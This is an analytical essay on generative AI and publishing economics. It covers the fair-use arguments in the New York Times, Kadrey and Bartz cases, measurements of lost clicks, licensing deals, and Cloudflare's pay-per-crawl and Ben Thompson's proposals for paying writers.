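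Thompson's argument depends on chatbots making mistakes, so it weakens as retrieval improves. A chatbot that reads the current Wirecutter page can list the right chairs and link to the review. It becomes more accurate by using the Times's latest work, and the more accurate it is, the less reason a reader has to click the link.

Thompson has since also argued that when everyone receives a different AI-written answer, a piece that many people have read becomes more valuable because they can talk about it. He calls such pieces "totem content". This argument could hold even if chatbots made no errors, but it applies better to a daily puzzle or a much-discussed column than to a vacuum-cleaner review.

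The Times's results are at least consistent with his optimism. According to OpenAI's brief, the paper passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, beating its target, and is growing fast enough to reach its next target of 15 million by the end of 2027. Digital advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was \$114 million, up 20.7 percent from a year earlier. OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb, who compared individual users' browsing and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the Times, the Daily News papers or Ziff Davis's sites. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his work without offering their own measurement.

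Goldfarb's comparison is better evidence than the growth figures, because growth doesn't show what the Times would have earned without ChatGPT. The company has spent years adding games, recipes and sports coverage to its subscription, which could have brought in new readers while chatbots took others away. The fourth factor also concerns the market for the copied articles, which can shrink while the company prospers. A finding about ChatGPT and website visits also doesn't cover Microsoft's Copilot. The publishers say Microsoft's own records show people clicking through to their sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search, although the figures are redacted in the public version of their brief.

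### *Kadrey v. Meta* and market dilution

A model might harm a writer's market without copying a sentence. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Chhabria held that the fourth factor could cover this kind of harm, known as market dilution. Meta had trained on the authors' books to build a tool that could produce what he called "a potentially endless stream of competing works". He thought that if those works pushed the authors' books out of the market, the harm should count even if none of them resembled the originals. He expected that plaintiffs would often win on this ground.

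The judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had barely argued the point and had little evidence for it. He stressed that he had not declared Meta's training lawful in general.

Alsup had rejected the theory two days earlier in *Bartz*. He compared the authors' complaint to worrying that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce an explosion of competing books, which copyright doesn't prevent. Chhabria answered that teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless works with very little effort.

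In Stratechery's *Content and Community* (July 2025), Thompson said that Judges Alsup and Chhabria were making the same point. He wrote that Chhabria clearly wanted to rule for the authors, but that doing so would have required proof of sales lost because customers used a model instead. Thompson considered such proof impossible, so he thought Alsup's comparison with a human reader held for legal purposes.

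If a publisher could show exactly how many sales it had lost to AI-written text that copied nothing, the two judges would disagree about whether those losses mattered. Alsup would still say that copyright doesn't protect the publisher from that competition, while Chhabria would count every lost sale as market harm.

Lost sales are also easier to trace than Thompson thinks. Economists estimate what would have happened otherwise by running experiments or by comparing people who use a product with people who don't. Goldfarb made such a comparison for OpenAI and found no lost visits, a finding that would be worthless too if lost visits were untraceable. PPC Land cites a randomised study which estimated that Google's AI summaries cut clicks to publishers by 39.8 percent. The study measured visits lost to AI answers, which is different from dilution, but it shows that this kind of loss can be estimated.

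The news publishers have tried to supply the evidence Chhabria wanted. They calculate from OpenAI's published prices that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about \$6,800, or less than a cent each. The Times spends nearly \$2 billion a year on about half a million works, roughly \$4,000 each. The publishers also point to Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

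These numbers show that AI can produce large numbers of articles cheaply, but not that those articles take readers from the Times. Thompson's theory predicts the opposite for a paper people seek out by name. The dilution argument seems to apply better to publishers that depend on search traffic and whose articles resemble many others.

The Justice Department called the theory "deeply flawed", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026). Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that individual copyrights are a poor fit for a speculative harm that falls on writers as a group. He allows for a narrower claim, which he calls "indirect expressive substitution". OpenAI listed Sag as a supporter, but Hendrix counts him among those who backed neither side.

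### Lost licensing fees

The publishers also claim that OpenAI deprived them of the fees it should have paid to use their articles. The objection is that this argument is circular, because OpenAI owed a fee only if it needed permission, and the fair use test is supposed to decide whether it did. Any copier who doesn't pay deprives the owner of a fee in that sense, so if every such loss counted, the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

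The appeals court whose rulings bind Stein has tried to limit this circularity. In 1994 it ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. It counted the lost fees because publishers already had a workable system for selling such permissions, but said judges should consider only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In 2006 it refused to count the fees a publisher had not paid for small reproductions of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. It held that the use was transformative, and that a copyright owner can't claim a transformative market by offering to sell licences in it.

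The briefs before Stein split the same way. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that robust markets for AI training licences now exist and that harm to them counts. Sag replies that owners can't control markets for transformative uses. He adds that developers signed some existing deals to get access to material or avoid a lawsuit, so those deals don't prove that developers would otherwise pay for permission to train. He also says that licensing on the scale of the internet is impossible.

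Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees, while the Philadelphia court in *Ross* counted a developing market for them after finding Ross's use barely transformative. Whether lost fees count therefore depends heavily on the first factor. If Stein decides that training is transformative, existing licences will probably not help the publishers much. They have a better claim to lost fees for retrieval, since a service that uses current articles to answer questions about the news is harder to call transformative.

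### Meredith Kopit Levien's answers

Thompson put his thesis to Kopit Levien in Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien* in April 2026. He asked what the lawsuit was meant to achieve. "They stole our stuff," she said, adding that they had used it to build products that compete with the Times. When he asked whether training or output worried her more, she didn't choose. She wanted fair payment for any use of the Times's work and control over how others use it.

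Thompson then asked whether AI recipes threatened the paper's cooking service and whether she had seen any effect. She did not mention a loss, and said the Times has more than 25,000 recipes, all tested and tasted by people. She expects brands and human-made work to matter more as good information gets harder to find. When Thompson reminded her of his 2024 headline and asked whether the numbers supported it, she told him to look at the company's results, but wouldn't predict the future.

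Much of this is Thompson's own argument, and OpenAI could cite it against her. But she was speaking as an executive with investors to reassure and a lawsuit in progress, so her confidence is weak evidence that AI has done no harm. Her position is also consistent, because a company can expect to survive a competitor and still object that the competitor used its work without paying.

Her last condition for a deal was that it fit the Times's long-term strategy of dealing directly with its readers. Even a licence that paid well would not meet that condition if those readers stayed in ChatGPT instead of going to the Times.

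## Who pays for writing when AI answers replace clicks

The Times can insist on dealing directly with its readers because it has more than 12 million subscribers. Most websites instead depend on search for visitors and on advertisers who pay to reach those visitors.

### Content for traffic

For most of the web's history, sites let Google copy their pages, and in return Google sent them visitors. The sites showed those visitors ads, many of them sold by Google. In *The Agentic Web and Original Sin* (Stratechery, May 2025), Thompson defends this exchange against critics who call advertising the web's original sin. He argues that readers got far more than they would have paid for, writers reached the largest possible audience, and advertisers found customers they otherwise couldn't have. Selling single articles for a few cents never worked. Card fees used up the payment, and writers had to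 bear the costs before they knew whether anyone would buy. Thompson thinks the biggest problem was that people hate deciding, page after page, whether to pay.

Thompson sees the exchange failing in several ways. People have moved to apps and social networks, which also suit advertisers better. Search results are full of pages written to rank well, and AI has made such pages cheaper to produce. ChatGPT and Google itself can now answer a question without sending the user to another site. Thompson also discusses analyst Eric Seufert's worry that an antitrust defeat over advertising could remove Google's last reason to support small sites.

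Two months later, *Content and Community* added a point that Thompson credits to Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and more than a fifth of the web uses it. A Google snippet copies a publisher's words but usually helps the publisher, because a searcher who wants the rest has to click. An AI summary rewords the facts, so it infringes less than the snippet, if it infringes at all, but it can answer the whole question and leave no reason to click. A publisher could therefore lose most of its search traffic to summaries that copyright doesn't stop, unless it can win a claim over the copies a chatbot makes when it fetches a page.

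### Lost clicks and crawled pages

The best measurements of lost clicks come from researchers with no commercial interest in the results. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result 8 percent of the time, about half as often as when it showed none. They clicked on a link inside the summary 1 percent of the time. Conroy cites these figures for Cloudflare in *Making AI search smarter*. Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle, so the searches in Pew's data that produced summaries might have led to fewer clicks anyway. The randomised study avoids this problem and still found a 39.8 percent drop in clicks.

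Publishers more often quote a different number, the pages an AI company's crawlers fetch for every visitor it sends back. In the first quarter of 2026 the ratio was about 24,000 to one for Anthropic, 1,300 to one for OpenAI and 5 to one for Google's search crawler, according to *Pay Per Crawl*, a glossary entry by the software vendor inblog that draws on Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare divides the number of pages a company's crawlers request by the number of visits that carry a referral tag from that company's sites. Visits from phone apps often carry no tag, so the ratio somewhat overstates how many pages AI companies crawl for each visitor they send.

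The ratio is also a poor measure of lost readers. A company could halve its ratio by crawling half as much, without sending sites any more visitors. Much of the crawling is also for training rather than answering questions. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, put training at 52 percent of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22 percent in spring 2025. They also say that human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled kinds of site fell by as much as 40 percent in under a year, but they don't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

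Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it gains when publishers are alarmed. Its headline numbers can also be hard to reconcile. *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026) put automated traffic at 30.5 percent of all web traffic in the first quarter of the year. By July, Weiss and her colleagues put the share above half. The two figures may count different things, but a reader of either could not tell. OpenAI has the opposite interest, and its expert found that ChatGPT did not reduce visits to the news plaintiffs' sites. Cloudflare and OpenAI could both be right, since people look for the Times by name but find a recipe blog through Google.

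### Licensing deals

Some publishers have replaced part of the lost revenue by selling AI companies access to their work. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 such agreements since 2023. The largest reported news deal is News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI, which the Wall Street Journal, a News Corp paper, valued at more than \$250 million over five years. In May 2025 the Times licensed its articles, recipes and sports coverage to Amazon. The deal lets Amazon train models on them and show summaries and excerpts in products such as its Alexa assistant. The Journal reported that Amazon pays \$20 million to \$25 million a year, around 1 percent of the nearly \$2 billion the Times says it spends each year on its work.

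In Stratechery's *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince*, from September 2025, Prince told Thompson that Google and OpenAI had paid Reddit \$120 million for 2024, seven times what the Times got for a roughly similar amount of text. He thinks Reddit got more because nobody else has its conversations, while a model can learn the same facts from several newspapers. Reddit had also blocked crawlers that didn't pay.

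Prince finds this encouraging because it suggests that unusual writing will earn more. It is less encouraging for newsrooms, because these prices are higher for material a buyer can't get elsewhere, regardless of what it cost to produce. Reddit's users write their posts for free, while a newspaper pays reporters to establish facts that other papers can repeat within the hour.

Thompson objects to the deals for two reasons. Start-ups can't afford them, so they protect the leading AI companies from competition. And a handful of contracts with favoured publishers won't fund as much new writing as AI will need. The Times's contract supports the second objection. When Prince predicted that most of the money would come through direct deals between large publishers and large AI companies, Thompson answered, "But that sucks for all the small guys."

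The publishers' case is partly one of principle, as Kopit Levien's demand for payment and control shows, and partly practical. A contract can specify what the buyer may display and for how long, and it brings in money now, while any general market for AI content is still experimental. Weiss and colleagues add that publishers got better terms when they blocked crawlers and could see which pages AI companies wanted. But they concede that licensing is unlikely to fully replace what publishers have lost in referrals, advertising and commissions. The concession deserves some weight because their company promotes this market.

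A deal can also disappear with the product it was written for. On 11 December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year licence for more than 200 characters, to be used mainly in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. *The Mouse and the Model* (Sag, 2025) reports that Disney would also invest \$1 billion in OpenAI. The licence did not let OpenAI train on Disney's films, according to newsletter writer rokosbas in *When Disney Licenses Its Magic*. Four days later, according to Stratechery's public summary, Thompson took the deal as a sign of how durable Disney's assets are and of OpenAI's rivalry with Google.

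In March 2026 OpenAI dropped Sora, which ended its partnership with Disney. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI was to pay for the licence in stock warrants rather than cash. The companies never finalised the agreement and no money changed hands, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*. The collapse doesn't refute Thompson, since Disney still owns Mickey Mouse, but it does make the deal a poor precedent for a publisher that needs money to pay its staff.

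### Thompson's marketplace

Thompson's alternative began as a response to Microsoft's May 2025 proposal for an "open agentic web", in which AI agents would visit websites on people's behalf. Microsoft backed the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside services, and added a tool that lets an agent query a website in ordinary language. Thompson liked the plan but thought it failed to provide for sites that live on advertising. A hotel site can sell a room to an agent, but an ad-supported site earns nothing from an agent's visit because the agent doesn't look at ads.

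His proposal has two parts. The first is to build stablecoin payments into the protocols that agents use. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar. Their fees can be tiny and they divide into very small amounts, so they can handle payments too small for cards. People would tire of deciding whether each page is worth a tenth of a cent, but software wouldn't. Thompson points out that online advertising already runs automated auctions for fractions of a penny every time someone loads a page.

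In the second part, AI companies would run an auction that pays sources based on how often AI answers cite them. Writers would then compete to produce what AI needs, much as websites once competed for search users.

Thompson's use of the word "auction" is puzzling. In an advertising auction, companies bid against each other for a place on the page, but Thompson doesn't say who would bid here or for what, and paying by citation needs only a formula. He admits the path is unclear and calls the outcome possible but "not probable".

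A small example with invented figures shows a problem with the formula. An AI company sets aside \$1,000 for answers about a city budget scandal. A local newspaper uncovered the scandal, a second site rewrote the newspaper's story, and a third turned it into questions and answers for chatbots to quote.

| Site | Cost of its page | Citations | Payment | Citations after the rewriter splits its page | Payment |
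|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | \$600 | 100 | \$100 | 100 | \$40 |
| Rewriter | \$5 | 500 | \$500 | 2,000 | \$800 |
| Question-and-answer site | \$5 | 400 | \$400 | 400 | \$160 |

The newspaper loses \$500 on the story, even though there would have been nothing to cite without it. Measuring the newspaper's contribution is hard. One could remove a source and check whether the answers get worse, but removing the newspaper would change nothing as long as the rewrite was still there. Paying whoever published first would help here, but not when two reporters work on the same story or when the first account is wrong.

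In the last two columns, the rewriter has split its page into four, and the chatbot cites each part as often as it used to cite the whole page. The newspaper's share falls to \$40, even though nobody has learned anything new. Thompson complains that people who write for search rankings have filled Google's results with junk, and paying for each citation would give them the same incentive.

If the company instead paid a fixed dollar per citation, splitting the page would raise its bill from \$1,000 to \$2,500. It would then have a reason to cite fewer or cheaper sources, or to answer from what the model had already learned, because those choices would determine what it owed.

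The company also has no clear reason to join. A rival that paid nothing could read the same rewrite and give the same answer. Every AI company needs people to keep writing, but each would prefer that its competitors pay the writers. Thompson's legal views weaken his own scheme, because if training is fair use and summaries barely infringe, the threat of a lawsuit won't persuade many companies to join.

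Prince has suggested a simpler pool, into which AI companies would pay \$1 a year for each monthly user. He told Thompson this would raise about \$10 billion, enough to replace all the advertising revenue outside the big social platforms. But the 2.5 billion people his own company estimates use AI would bring in only \$2.5 billion, unless each person is counted once for every service they use. A dollar a *month* from some 830 million users would reach his total, so he may have misspoken. Under his proposal, each AI company would rank sources by how reputable and how new their material was. That is a better test than counting citations, but it still leaves the ranking to the company that pays.

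### Pay per crawl

Prince thinks AI companies will pay for content if it is scarce, and that Cloudflare can create this scarcity because it can refuse a crawler before it reaches a site. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) announced on 1 July that the company would block AI crawlers by default unless their operators paid. The default covered only training crawlers on domains new to Cloudflare, and domain owners could change it. In September, Prince told Thompson that Cloudflare had not blocked search or retrieval for anyone, so the policy did not restrict the AI answers that replace clicks.

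Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025), from the same day, set out a way to charge. A site owner can let a given crawler in free, block it, or charge it one flat price for any page on the site. The crawler first registers with Cloudflare and signs its requests cryptographically, so that no other crawler can pose as it. A paid visit then goes like this:

1. The crawler asks for a page.
2. Cloudflare refuses with "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers reserved long ago and hardly anyone used, and states the price.
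3. The crawler asks again and agrees to that price. It can also skip the refusal by naming the most it will pay in its first request.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page and records the charge. It later bills the crawler's operator and pays the site.

Cloudflare's developer guide *Crawl pages* gives an example charge of one cent per page. At that price, OpenAI's 1,300 pages per visitor would cost it \$13 for each person it sent, far more than a site normally earns from showing a visitor ads. But OpenAI would not keep crawling at that rate if it had to pay. Conroy says that more than half of the requests from well-behaved crawlers fetch pages that haven't changed, and a price would eliminate those requests first.

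Under a flat price, a page of television listings also costs as much as a year-long investigation, and an AI company that pays for one crawl may use the page in thousands of answers. By July 2026 Cloudflare had largely accepted this criticism. Conroy called crawling "a crude measure of value" and announced a move to Pay Per Use, in which AI companies pay when their answers or search results draw on a page. The first partners, both much smaller than OpenAI and Google, were Ceramic.ai, which pays when a publisher's page appears in its search results, and You.com, whose agents can buy single pieces of premium content.

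Cloudflare has also built something close to the first half of Thompson's proposal. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a service that lets a site charge agents for a page or a dataset, with payment in stablecoins over an open protocol called x402.

Progress since has been slow. Classmethod's *Let's change the world with x402* (2026) reports that pay per crawl was still in closed beta in April 2026, nine months after its launch. Southern's *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (2026) reports that the Monetization Gateway had reached the same stage by 1 October. Pay Per Use entered beta on 30 September, and Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) explains that it relies on AI companies to report when they have used a publisher's work. This is the same problem as in the example, because the buyer keeps the count. Weiss and colleagues' review of the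 first year contains many figures, but none for earnings from pay per crawl.

OpenAI buys hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed, Prince said in November, according to *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI has a commercial reason to buy the hints, since they save it money on wasted crawling, but that decision is separate from whether to pay for the writing itself.

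Cloudflare has meanwhile tightened its blocking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that from 15 September 2026 the company's defaults keep training bots off pages that carry advertisements. The reseller Softprom's *Cloudflare Empowers the Agentic Internet* adds that the defaults shut out agents and any crawler that mixes search with AI uses. Google's crawler does both. Weiss and colleagues say Google supplies about 88 percent of referrals, so few sites that live on advertising could do without it. Thompson had pressed Prince on this, and Prince offered to bet that within a year Google would let publishers opt out of its AI summaries and stay in search. Ten months later his company was still complaining that publishers couldn't do so.

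The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare declares content independence* (2025) objects to Cloudflare's own position. It describes the policy as a new phase of "data enclosure", in which an intermediary helps fence off material that used to be open. Thompson asked Prince whether Cloudflare hoped to be the market maker. Prince said others would compete for the job if it proved profitable, and that Cloudflare did not want to judge which content was good.

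### Token creators and totems

Thompson supports Cloudflare's effort but doubts that it will save the publishers who asked for it. He expects a new kind of company, which he calls "token creators", to write specifically for AI models and dominate whatever market appears. He cites Facebook as a precedent: when large consumer brands boycotted its advertising in 2020, the company hardly suffered because small firms built on Facebook advertising bought the space. He thinks existing publishers will also sell to AI companies, but that their current readers and business models will hold them back.

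The precedent applies well to writing that anyone can produce once they know what is wanted, such as product comparisons or instructions, but less well to news. A firm that writes for AI still has to get a reporter into the courtroom or persuade an official to talk, and established newsrooms already have the staff and contacts for that. If payment is by citation, the cheapest token creator may well be the rewriter in the example.

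Thompson thinks most publishers that depend on advertising will fail, and that AI is only speeding up a decline that began with the internet. The click data are consistent with this for sites that depend on search traffic. Advertising can still work where readers come directly, as the Times's recent growth shows. Thompson still advises publishers, as he did before ChatGPT, to become destination sites and sell subscriptions. Subscriptions also spare readers the tedium of deciding whether to pay for each article.

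He also imagines communities forming around totem content, much as fans gather around a football match. So far, this is more a hope than a business plan. When he raised the idea with Kopit Levien in April 2026, he said no content company had ever solved community, and she agreed.

Thompson sells subscriptions to essays that he hopes people will discuss, so his forecast favours his own business. He writes that he is "obviously" biased on the point. He also told Prince that his model has a limit. His subscriber updates usually open by quoting a journalist who gathered the news he analyses, and he agreed that somebody still has to do that reporting.
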